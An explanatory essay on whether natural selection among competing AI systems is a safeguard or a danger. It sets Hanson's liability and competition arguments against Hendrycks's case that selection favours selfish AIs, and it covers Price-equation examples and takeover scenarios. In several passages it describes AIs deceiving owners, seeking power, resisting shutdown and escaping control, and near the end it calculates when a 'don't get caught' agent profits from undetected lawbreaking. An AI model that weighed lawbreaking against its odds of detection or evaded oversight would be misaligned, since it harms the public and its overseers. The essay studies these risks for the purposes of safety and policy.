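# Natural selection among AI systems: safeguard or danger?

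## Natural selection without biology

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some variants spread or survive more than others, and later versions resemble earlier ones. Charles Darwin developed the idea for plants and animals, but it doesn't require genes, and people have since applied it to firms, ideas and software. For artificial intelligence, the population is the set of AI systems in use at a given time. The question is which kinds of system become more common as companies, governments and private users keep some, drop others and build new ones from the old.

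People with similar forecasts of that population disagree about whether to welcome it. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, the economist Robin Hanson expected many organisations to supply many AIs, with law and competition pushing each supplier to make its systems behave lawfully. He found this reassuring. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, also expected many AIs shaped by competition, but in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) he concluded that the competition could cause humanity to lose control of its future.

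They both set aside the forecast that a single AI ends up in charge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making body at the top, strong enough to block any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a future that still contains "a large number of similarly influential agents", as Katja Grace put it in *Event: Multipolar AI Workshop with Robin Hanson* (2015). One way to get from many AIs to a singleton is a fast takeoff, in which one AI suddenly improves itself far beyond all rivals. Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, called this "foom" and described it as taking hours to months. Bostrom's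 later book *Superintelligence* reserves "fast" for takeoffs that last minutes to days, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*.

A singleton would have no rivals for selection to act on. Bostrom noted that it could also deliberately change which traits succeed among the agents living under it. He listed this as a point in favour of having a singleton, since he saw no firm reason to expect evolutionary pressure always to push in desirable directions. He raised this worry about selection well before chatbots made it topical.

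### The three conditions

The usual recipe for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness passes from parent to offspring. Hendrycks restates them for AI like this:

- **Variation:** the systems differ in some trait.
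- **Retention:** later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** different variants spread at different rates.

Lewontin stressed how little natural selection requires. It doesn't depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance is enough, and it doesn't require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will make up a growing share of the total, though it takes nothing from the other. Similarly, in a growing market like AI, a product can gain customers every year while its market share shrinks until it is negligible.

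Later philosophers found flaws in Lewontin's recipe. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagined a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, but in the next generation height makes no difference to the number of offspring. The population becomes taller even though fitness is not heritable. So only the trait has to persist, and Hendrycks's wording fits this better than Lewontin's original.

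Godfrey-Smith also addresses two likely objections about AI, that engineers change the systems on purpose and that people choose which ones to keep. He argues that Darwinian evolution can work with directed variation and that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Dog breeding, for example, is also a selection process. He concedes that selection may explain less of the outcome when variation is directed, which is a significant concession for AI because most changes to AI systems are directed.

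Variation is the easiest condition to meet. Hendrycks expects AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to differ in their goals, picture of the world and planning ability, because an army, a retailer and a private user want different things. They would also differ in their side-constraints, the limits on how they may pursue their goals. For example, one company might tell its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous company might tell its agent not to get caught breaking it.

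Retention is more complicated, because AI systems pass on traits in several ways. The simplest is through a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole trained model as the organism, which reproduces through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs) and the training of the next generation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among the models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them, and found a significant resemblance between models of the same family. This is roughly the heredity Godfrey-Smith requires, which is only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations.

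Natural selection can also act on system prompts, the standing instructions that deployers give models before any task begins, even when they are only a few sentences of English. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a market in which every agent used the same underlying model and only the prompt passed, with alterations, from parents to successors. The prompts provided enough variation and heredity for selection to work on. This matters because a handful of models underlie a very large number of products.

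Designs and habits can also be inherited, though more loosely. Hendrycks counts a model trained from scratch as a descendant if its developers reuse an earlier architecture, dataset or training environment. He also counts imitation, where a firm passes on some traits of a rival's successful product by mimicking it, without using its code.

He writes that any similarity between generations satisfies the heredity condition. That is fair enough for selection in general, but heredity works trait by trait, and it is much harder to show that AIs inherit the traits people worry about than to show that they inherit something. A new model may inherit its predecessor's skill at programming but not its readiness to bend rules, if the developers add new safety training in between. Selection for rule-bending in one generation would then have little effect on the next.

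### Fitness is not merit

AI systems clearly show differential fitness, since some attract many users and imitators while others disappear. Fitness here means the rate at which a variant spreads through copying, survival or imitation, so it depends on how quickly a variant is reproduced as well as how many copies result. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that both split into two offspring, one type after one day and the other after two days. Each individual has the same number of offspring, but if the types start in equal numbers, the faster one outnumbers the slower by 32 to 1 after ten days. Similarly, an AI design that firms can copy and redeploy in a week has an advantage over an equally popular one that takes them a month.

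An AI system can be fitter without being better. Hendrycks lists usefulness to the user among the traits that would help an AI spread, followed immediately by merely *appearing* useful. An AI that is inconvenient to switch off will tend to outlast one that its operators can remove easily, regardless of how well either serves its users.

Many biological traits spread without benefiting their carriers, and Lewontin's examples from fungi show selection acting on such traits at two levels. In one mutant strain of the mould *Neurospora*, abnormal mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) replace normal ones, apparently by suppressing their replication. In a mutant of another fungus, *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle also spreads within the cell, but a fungus left with only the abnormal kind dies, which limits the particle's spread. Similarly, software agents that cut corners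 could take over more and more of the work inside a company, and the company could then be sued for what they did.

No one has to intend the result, either. The agents in the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been scheming to survive. The population changed because bankrupt agents left and altered copies of profitable ones entered. A buyer can also select for looser rules without wanting them, by choosing the agent that finishes the job soonest, if looser rules are what made it faster.

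### The Price equation

The three conditions tell us that a population can change, without telling us how much or which way. For that there is a formula. In 1970 George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to alteration in copying. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in essentially this form:

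Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z is the amount of the trait each parent has, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from parents to offspring. Relative fitness, w, is a parent's growth divided by the average growth, so it averages 1 across the population. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of w times z minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait also spread more. In the last term, which Gardner calls transmission, Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average across all parents.

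If a parent makes up a share q of the old population, its offspring make up a share q·w of the new one. The old average is the sum of q·z over all parents, and the new average is the sum of q·w·(z + Δz). The change in the average is therefore the sum of q·w·z minus the sum of q·z, plus the sum of q·w·Δz. Because w averages 1, the difference between the first two sums is the covariance of w and z, and the last sum is the transmission term.

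Suppose that half of 100 AI deployments have strict side-constraints ("do not break the law") and half have loose ones ("do not get caught"). Let z be 1 for a loose system and 0 for a strict one, so that the average of z is the loose share, 50%. Suppose also that each loose system leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that a strict one leaves, perhaps because it has more ways to get a job done. After one round there are 60 loose systems and 50 strict ones. Average growth is 1.1, so the relative fitness w of a loose system is 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. The average of w times z is half of that, 0.545, and subtracting 1 × 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.045. Copying is faithful, so the transmission term is zero and the loose share rises by 4.5 percentage points.

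The same arithmetic applies to two variations. In the first, buyers penalize loose systems, which leave only 0.9 copies for every 1.0 that strict systems leave. In the second, loose systems keep their original advantage, but developers retrain 10% of the loose copies to be strict after the first round of selection.

| Case | Loose and strict systems after one round | Selection | Transmission | Loose share |
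|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looseness pays | 60 and 50 | +4.5 points | 0 | 54.5% |
| Buyers punish looseness | 45 and 50 | −2.6 points | 0 | 47.4% |
| Looseness pays, developers retrain 10% | 54 and 56 | +4.5 points | −5.5 points | 49.1% |

Small differences compound. If loose systems keep the same advantage each round and there is no retraining, their number grows from 50 to about 310 in ten rounds while the number of strict systems stays at 50, which brings the loose share to 86%. If buyers keep punishing looseness instead, the loose share falls to about 26% over the same period.

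Suppose developers use retraining to convert 10% of the loose copies in every round. The loose share settles at 40% rather than disappearing, because at that level each round of selection restores exactly what retraining removes. To eliminate loose systems under these assumptions, developers would have to convert at least one loose copy in six every round, for as long as looseness remained an advantage.

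The speed of selection also depends on how common a trait is at the start. Gardner shows that the selection term equals the slope of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait, so selection has little effect when nearly all the systems are alike. If only one system in a thousand were loose at first, the same 1.2 advantage would need 38 rounds to bring the loose share to half. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly finds, in its own model, that natural selection can be extremely slow when the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. Change is faster when systems pass on improvements they have acquired (Lamarckian inheritance), and faster still when they generate and select variants of themselves, provided they learn well enough. In AI, one software update can alter every copy at once. The paper warns that this speed could also lead AI systems sooner to whatever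 behaviour a mistaken objective favours.

The equation is an identity rather than a forecast. It is true of any two populations whose members can be matched as parents and offspring, and some critics have called it empty for that reason. Gardner mentions that they compare it to the answer of a footballer who, asked how his team will win, says it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this answer is useful to someone who doesn't yet know what counts as winning, and that the equation likewise defines selection.

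That is a fair defence, but it also limits what either side of the dispute over AI can show with the equation. The equation supports the three conditions, as Hendrycks says, but it can't show that looseness is an advantage. Whether the right number is 1.2 or 0.9 depends on buyers, courts and rival firms, and Hanson's optimism largely assumes something like 0.9. He also counts on suppliers to test their systems closely and catch misbehaviour, which is an assumption about transmission. The direction of change depends on who does the selecting and on what happens in the copying, and different parties may control the two. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models such a split on a branching tree of possible programs. People decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive, but the AIs design the descendants.

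## The economists' case that competition keeps AI in check

### Markets as natural selection

Economists used natural selection to explain markets long before anyone applied it to AI. Standard theory assumed that firms maximize their profits. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that maximizing profit can't guide a firm's actions when the firm can't foresee the results of its choices. He proposed looking instead at which firms survive. Profitable firms stay in business and those that lose money disappear, whatever their owners intended.

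Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although none of the travellers knows. Alchian then added back some of the foresight that real firms have. Firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and sometimes hit on something new by copying badly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection, which is close to the list of conditions Hendrycks later applied to AI.

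Success in this sense is relative. Alchian wrote that, as in a race, the award goes to the fastest even if all the competitors loaf. Success can also come from luck, which he illustrated with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. A million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. We can therefore infer little about the quality of a firm or an AI product from its long life unless we know how many others started.

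According to the history *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire the paper for bringing biology back into economics, while their mainstream rivals read it as a defence of profit maximization. Milton Friedman made that defence in 1953, arguing that if firms that fail to maximize profit go under, economists may treat the survivors as if they all maximize it. In his doctoral thesis, Sidney Winter used simple models of an industry to examine this claim. Winter recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

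Later work also challenged Friedman's view. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) report their own result that inefficient firms can drive efficient ones out of a market. Which firm is more profitable depends on prices, and prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, so the ranking of firms by profit can keep shifting.

Winter and his colleague Richard Nelson built a general theory on similar ideas in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). The firms in their theory want profit but don't calculate the best way to get it. They follow decision rules, search for better ones and copy each other, and the most profitable tend to push the rest out of business. In the book's simulations, success made further success more likely, so even an industry of many equal firms tended to become concentrated. This tendency was stronger where technology changed quickly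 and weaker where firms spent their effort on imitating rather than innovating.

None of this shows whether the firms that win are good for anyone else. The economist Robert Frank thinks they often aren't. In *Paralysis*, the introductory chapter of *The Darwin Economy* (first published in 2011), Frank (2012) suggests that Adam Smith's invisible hand, which turns self-interest to the common good, may be almost an exception to how competition usually works. He takes the general rule from Darwin, who saw that the interests of individuals and groups often diverge.

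Frank's favourite example is the bull elk, which he described to the biologist David Sloan Wilson in the interview *Sorry Adam Smith, the Father of Economics is Charles Darwin*. Keener eyesight helps both an individual hawk and hawks in general. But an elk's antlers, which span four feet and weigh forty pounds, help it only against other elk, and they make it easy prey when wolves chase it into the woods. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would still win their fights and all of them would be safer, but no bull would gain if only its own antlers shrank. Frank sees the same pattern in the signs along a commercial road, where each business needs a sign bigger and brighter than its neighbours'.

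Economists had always known that people lie and steal when they can get away with it, but Frank's examples are legal and voluntary, and the people involved have no reason to regret their choices. He would tax such behaviour rather than ban it.

Economists never reached a consensus that market selection serves everybody. For AI, much depends on how many of the traits that help a system sell are useful in themselves, like eyesight, and how many only give an advantage over rivals, like antlers. Accuracy in reading X-rays is presumably like eyesight. An AI negotiator's skill at outbluffing other AI negotiators looks more like antlers, since each buyer needs a better negotiator only because other buyers have one.

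### Hanson's four premises

In his Quillette essay, Hanson treats AIs as partly like workers and partly like machines, and reasons from what economists know about both. He calls the most likely outcome "lawful capitalism", in which change comes in small steps, even if they come quickly. He bases this forecast on four premises.

**Innovation is mostly incremental.** Hanson says that even the industrial revolution was fast without being "lumpy", meaning that single breakthroughs rarely changed everything at once. As evidence, he points out in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that the most cited research papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and that the performance of the best locomotive of each period rose fairly smoothly from about 1800 on.

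A fast takeoff would require a single, very large advance. An AI would have to find a way to improve itself that was far faster than any earlier method, worked across a wide range of tasks and kept working over many orders of magnitude. It would also have to become an agent with goals of its own, those goals would have to change radically, and its owners would have to fail to notice all this. Hanson put the chance of the whole sequence at "much less than one percent".

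Hanson's figure of "much less than one percent" depends on his list of conditions. In the LessWrong thread *What are reasonable AI fears?*, a reader objected that an AI's goals needn't change, because they could be wrong before it started to improve, and that companies were already building agents. If there are six independent conditions, each with a 40% chance, the chance of all six is 0.4%. If two of them are unnecessary, it rises to 2.6%, and it rises further if the remaining ones tend to occur together. Hanson may still be right that a takeoff is unlikely, but a figure that low is hard to defend with a chain of conditions like this.

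His views on lumpiness also led him to misjudge timing. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks far too long seven years later. But the essay's argument depends only on no single project getting far ahead of the others, which can hold even if progress is very fast.

**Many organisations supply AIs.** Hanson expects the best AI in each area to have many rivals of similar ability. His argument about propaganda relies on this. He argues that teams of advertisers and game designers have long been able to outwit any individual, and that we are protected because we hear many competing persuaders and trust other teams to advise us. He expects this to work with AI too.

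But incremental innovation doesn't guarantee many suppliers. In Nelson and Winter's simulations, firms could pull ahead without a dramatic breakthrough because each success helped bring about the next, and fast-moving industries became more concentrated. Imitation limited this concentration. AI developers imitate each other a great deal, by copying designs and by distillation, so Hanson's premise is plausible. But it depends on copying staying cheap, and leading developers have a strong incentive to prevent that.

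**Customers, liability and testing shape what AIs value.** Hanson writes that the organisations that make AIs and the customers who use them "roughly" choose the values their AIs act on. They see those values in everyday behaviour and can test them in unusual situations. They have good reason to keep checking because they mostly bear the harm themselves when something goes wrong. He compares the worst failures to a military coup or to managers who steal from a company's owners, which are bad but usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

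LessWrong readers disagreed about whether developers can choose an AI's values even roughly. One said the technology couldn't do it. Another pointed out that GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, behaved much more as its makers intended than it reportedly had before its final training. That reply is fair for ordinary use, but it doesn't settle how a model would behave in situations its developers never tested.

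Even a developer with perfect control would have to want the right thing. Customers tend to reward what they can see and measure, which can change traits they never thought about. One market simulated by Pilgrim and colleagues penalized agents for every word fragment they produced but not for mistakes. The population came to write less but also became much less accurate, because brevity and inaccuracy go together in these models.

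AI systems can also harm outsiders. Hanson accepts that firms sometimes cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, or hurt everyone a little through pollution, but says such cases are rare, which Frank disputes. If an AI sales agent wins business by flooding inboxes across the country, both its maker and its user may be pleased. Testing won't prevent this, because the agent is doing what they want.

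**Law and fear of retaliation prevent revolt.** Many people worry that AIs will lack the kindness that stops humans from robbing and killing each other. Hanson replies that economists don't think kindness is the main thing stopping us. Working adults could kill all the retired people and take their property, but they fear legal punishment and social disapproval. A violent grab for property is also hard to organise, and whoever carries out the first one has to worry about being the target of the next. AIs could face the same deterrents even if they don't care about us.

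The comparison with retired people is weaker than it looks. Working adults expect to be old one day, so they have a personal interest in keeping old people's property safe. AIs will never become human. If they could reliably distinguish seizing property from humans from seizing it from one another, seizing human property would set a much less worrying precedent for them. Hanson could answer that AIs would differ among themselves as much as people do, and that many would side with human partners against other AIs. That seems possible, but then the safeguard is the division among AIs, and we'd want to know what keeps them divided.

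Deterrence also requires someone who can catch and punish the offender. Hanson notes that humans deceive too, and that we deal with this by testing people in unusual situations and watching them more closely when circumstances change. A LessWrong reader answered that checks designed for deceptive humans may fail against a much more capable deceiver. This objection is strongest against Hanson's case for a distant future. His comparison with human employees is reasonable as long as AIs remain about as capable as the people and other AIs that check them.

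### What Hanson concedes

Hanson's essay is a reply to "doomers", but it concedes a lot. He divides the world into the AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need (such as hardware, energy and land), and everyone else. If all three groups save at similar rates and suffer similar rates of theft, then as AI improves the first two will become richer relative to the third, which includes almost everyone today.

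If this happened gradually, people would have time to adjust. Hanson thinks a sudden change is less likely but worth preparing for. In that case, most people would lose most of their wealth, including their ability to earn a living wage, and without enough charity most humans might starve.

AIs wouldn't earn much from their labour either. Because it is easy to make more of them, he expects competition to hold their wages near subsistence, roughly what it costs to keep them running. He argues that freeing AIs would therefore cost their owners very little, and he advises against enslaving any AI that could plausibly resent it. But near-subsistence AI wages are part of the problem for humans who live by their work, because anyone who offers the same service has to compete with that price.

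He also expects AIs to take a share for themselves. When owners can't see exactly what is going on in a business, its managers can serve their own interests, and economists call what they gain "agency rents". AIs doing work their owners can't follow could collect such rents too, and the owners would have to offer them incentives, as firms already do with managers.

AIs might eventually hold most of the wealth, and humans "might no longer be at the center of running our civilization", even if they lived comfortably. An AI economy could also grow so quickly that people would see thousands of years' worth of change in a lifetime. Hanson thinks it plausible, though not certain, that emulations of human brains will stay competitive for a long time, and he takes some comfort in this because he regards them as far more human than other AIs.

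The picture resembles what safety writers call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence because the economy, the state and culture no longer depend on them. Hanson finds it tolerable if AIs earn their positions under the rules we already use to decide which humans run things. So he and the safety writers disagree partly about what to expect and partly about what would count as a disaster.

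### Liability and insurance

Hanson is confident in law but also proposes changing it. In the essay, he suggests extending liability, and perhaps requiring insurance, where an AI's failure could hurt outsiders more than the organisation that made it. He worked out a version for the fast takeoff in the blog post *Foom Liability*. He wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and impose little burden if it was low, so that people who disagreed about the risk could still support it.

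Hanson's argument relies on near misses. For every AI that hides its plans, escapes its owners and kills everyone, he expects many more to try some of this and fail. If owners face heavy penalties for these failures, they'll work to prevent them, which should also reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

He would make the liability strict, which means that owners pay for damage even if they were careful. Courts already treat dynamite and pet tigers this way, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough. The damages would follow a formula:

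D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners were negligent in monitoring it
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
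- it stole property from people other than its owners

Suppose M is $1 million, F is 2 and an AI does $9 million of damage. The owner owes $10 million if none of the conditions are met, $80 million if three are, and $2.56 billion if all eight are. Since M is above zero, an incident that did almost no damage could still be expensive if it came close to something worse. Owners would have to carry insurance, because a small company could otherwise go bankrupt instead of paying.

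Some people who disagree with Hanson about the danger also support the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the fast-takeoff scenario, said he could see it helping if governments enforced it worldwide. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, argues for punitive damages on similar grounds, because no court could collect after a true catastrophe and so courts have to act on smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. A LessWrong response, also called *Foom Liability*, at first saw the policy as a near-total ban on advanced AI. On reflection, it preferred the policy to a pause and called for the most ambitious laboratories to insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

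The scheme works only if AIs fail at harmful behaviour before they succeed at it, and someone notices the failures. An AI that deceived its owners clumsily would cost them a fortune, but they would lose nothing to a skilled deceiver until it was too late. Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing incidents without removing the underlying danger. Still, the scheme is a serious answer to Frank's objection and close to his own remedy, since it puts a price on harmful behaviour. The safeguard would then be competition under a particular legal regime, which legislators would first have to adopt.

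Hanson proposes "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs. Individuals, or benefactors on their behalf, would buy the policies. The payouts would come from a worldwide portfolio of assets that gain in that event, such as AI companies, hardware and land. He prefers this to a basic income funded by local taxes because the new AI economy might be spread very unevenly around the world, which would leave some governments with little to tax.

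This is clever, since the fund would be worth most when people needed it. But a policy that pays only after a sudden change wouldn't help someone whose wages decline over twenty years, and people without savings may never buy one. A commenter on Hanson's blog asked whether anyone could be confident that insurers and markets would still be solvent in such a strange future. Holders would also need courts willing to enforce their claims against a much richer AI economy.

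### Economists gave the darker warning first

The economist Hanson described a similarly dark outcome a quarter of a century before Hendrycks did, so Hendrycks's warning is less of a reversal of the economists' argument than it can seem.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what would happen to a civilization that spread from star to star. He assumed that colonists would have varied values, that each colony could choose its own strategy, and that nobody could enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems. Colonists would then get whatever they reached first.

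If x is the distance from one colony to the next and T is the time between their foundings, the frontier advances at x/T. Among strategies that leave at least one successful new colony for each old one, those with the highest x/T will eventually be the only ones at the front. Colonists who pause to enjoy what they have, or send out fewer ships to save resources, fall behind. This happens whatever most of the original colonists wanted, as long as some wanted to hurry or their values could change.

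*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes how such colonists would live. They would spend little on luxuries, strip each star system as fast as they could and ignore what happened to it after they left. On average, only one of the ships each colony launched would survive to found another colony. Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants. He wrote that the colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives.

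The argument depends on having many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops. If ships could cross very long distances in one trip, there would be few generations and selection would have much less time to act. This is a good objection for colonists, but it is less reassuring about AI, where a new generation can appear within months.

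Hanson's two positions can be reconciled because his colonists compete without law, while the AI companies in his 2023 essay compete under it. In a mailing-list discussion of the 1998 paper, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, he explained that property rights would slow the frontier down if anyone could enforce them, but that the resources needed to catch colonists who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In 2008 he added that a strong and stable central government could prevent the race by holding all colonists to similar behaviour, provided it acted before the fastest ones got away.

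So the optimistic forecast for AI assumes that enforcers can keep up with the systems they police. Hanson has reasons to expect this on Earth, where AIs need data centres and electricity, and their owners can be located. But he has also described what competition selects for when enforcement fails.

Nick Bostrom, whom Hanson thanked for comments on the 1998 paper, applied the worry to minds instead of spaceships in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which people can copy and redesign minds, and asked whether the things that make life worthwhile would still be useful enough to survive. Humour, play, love and perhaps consciousness itself might take up resources that competitors without them could use elsewhere. Uploaded people might hand over one mental task after another to more efficient software until nobody was left to enjoy the results. Evolution could keep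 producing complex and intelligent systems while gradually eliminating everything we care about.

Bostrom considered whether minds that value such things could protect themselves by working hard and saving, and doubted that this would last against rivals that valued only growth. He concluded that under some conditions a singleton would be the only remedy. This complicates the economists' complaint that writers on AI risk were preoccupied with a singleton and ignored competition, since competition was one of Bostrom's reasons for wanting a singleton.

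In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, brought the argument to machine learning without relying on a fast takeoff. In the first half, AI makes us much better at getting what we can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, and less good at getting what we want, such as a fall in actual crime. Society slowly loses its ability to correct course. In the second half, training produces systems that seek influence, because doing so helps them score well on many different tests. These systems behave well as they spread through the economy, until a war or some other shock sets off a general breakdown. Christiano compared this with competitive economies and natural ecosystems, where patterns that expand their influence also tend to take over.

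Hanson replied in a blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, and described the exchange to AI Impacts later that year. He had understood Christiano to be saying that smarter agents are harder to control, and he knew of nothing in the research on agency problems to support that. He makes the same point in the 2023 essay. By Hanson's account, Christiano answered that he hadn't been describing an agency problem and was worried about a redistribution of wealth. Hanson was "baffled" by this. He said that large social changes often redistribute wealth, and he couldn't see why this one should be worse or more sudden.

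The research Hanson relies on is relevant, since lawyers and fund managers often know far more than their clients and the clients mostly cope. But it covers only human agents, whose abilities fall within a fairly narrow range, so the lack of findings about much smarter agents isn't strong evidence that clients could cope with them. Hanson's reply, as he recounts it, also deals with how an owner should manage a given agent, while the second half of Christiano's argument was about which agents would be left to manage after many rounds in which those that gained influence stayed in use.

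## The argument that selection favours selfish AIs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper Hendrycks released in March 2023, argues that the most influential AIs of the future will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to make theirs kind. He wrote it for a general audience, using many examples from the animal world and no equations.

### Many AIs instead of one

Hendrycks doubts that a single AI will suddenly take control of the world. He argues that customers have different needs, that a group of specialists usually outperforms a group of identical members, and that several AIs can work in parallel while a single one would have to do tasks one at a time. AIs are also improving at one kind of task after another, so he doesn't expect one to go suddenly from incompetence to mastery of everything. Hanson makes a similar case for incremental innovation and many suppliers.

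He even uses competition to argue against the field's best-known thought experiment, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. He objects that such an AI wouldn't be very fit if its rivals had no such obsession, because it couldn't use the steel it turned into paperclips to outgrow them.

The paper's optimistic scenario has one dominant supplier. A fictional company called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop a rival. Its researchers are trustworthy and resist the temptations of power, so nearly all the world's AIs are benevolent. Hendrycks considers this highly improbable. Still, the scenario shows how far he is from Hanson, who would find OpenMind's monopoly alarming and would welcome the competitors that Hendrycks thinks would spoil the outcome.

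### Two premises

The argument rests on two claims. The first is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The second is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to steer it. If both are true, it isn't enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, since others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

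Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. By one estimate, these killings account for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would lose out to genes that made them kill other males' cubs. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave those birds to feed the young. Neither animal needs to feel malice or know that it is spreading its genes.

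He writes that an AI has behaved selfishly under this broad definition if it takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, even if it doesn't know what a human is. The same is true of a chatbot so charming that its users can't bear to see it deleted. For simplicity, he also counts AIs as selfish if they are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans.

Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. The power loom also spread at the expense of weavers, but it didn't cause people to lose control of civilization. Hendrycks's case for catastrophe depends on more specific traits, such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to being switched off. But he writes in an appendix that selfishness doesn't necessarily entail power-seeking or self-preservation, since an agent may spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or dying for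 its relatives. Each of these traits therefore needs its own argument.

His answer about looms is that many things evolve without threatening us, either because they aren't agents (car designs) or because they can't exist without people (political parties). But AI agents can act for themselves, and they may eventually be able to exist without us.

To support the claim that selection may dominate, Hendrycks argues that AIs will easily meet all three conditions for natural selection. Selection is then certain to occur, and he thinks the only open question is how intense it will be. He expects it to be more intense if AIs adapt quickly, there are many varied AIs, and companies or countries compete hard.

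This leaves out the direction of selection, which matters at least as much. One of the paper's own examples is the history of web browsers. Microsoft used its market power to push Internet Explorer, but people abandoned it because it was slow, unstable and insecure. Google's Chrome did so well that Microsoft now builds its own browser on the same technology. Intense competition gave users better browsers.

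The paper cites the field's history as evidence that AI developers have given up some transparency at each step in exchange for performance. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself and could also master Go, but its reasons for a move were much harder to understand. Large language models then picked up abilities that their makers hadn't planned and sometimes discovered only after release, including knowledge of how to build bombs.

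This is good evidence that competition can select against a safety property everyone would have liked to keep, but weaker evidence that AI became less safe overall. Deep Blue was harmless mainly because it could only play chess, and no transparent program with the abilities of a modern language model has ever existed for comparison.

### "Don't get caught"

The argument centres on a comparison of two agents, one with the side-constraint "don't break the law" and the other with "don't get caught breaking the law". Hendrycks expects the second to do better in general because it has more options. It may hardly ever break the law, but unlike the first, it can do so when that would be useful and nobody would notice.

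In an invented example, each agent handles 1,000 jobs a year, and on 20 of them an illegal shortcut would save $50,000. The chance of getting caught is 5% and the fine is $300,000, so the expected fine is $15,000. The looser agent gains $35,000 on average each time it takes the shortcut, which puts it $700,000 ahead over the year.

The two agents behave identically on the other 980 jobs. An inspector who checked 50 jobs at random would have a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 20 where they differ. The owner may see only that one agent is more profitable, and keep it for that reason.

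If the fine rises to $1.2 million, the expected fine is $60,000, which is more than the shortcut saves. A loose agent that judges the odds correctly will now obey the law and do as well as the strict one. But if it believes the chance of getting caught is only 2%, it will keep taking the shortcut and lose $10,000 on average each time, or $200,000 over the year.

Breaking the law generally pays when the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a 5% chance of detection, the fine has to be more than 20 times the gain to remove the advantage. Hendrycks allows for this, since one version of his looser instruction tells the agent to risk getting caught if the fines don't exceed the profits. This calculation is also a good argument for something like Hanson's liability formula, which multiplies the damages when an AI has deceived people or stolen property.

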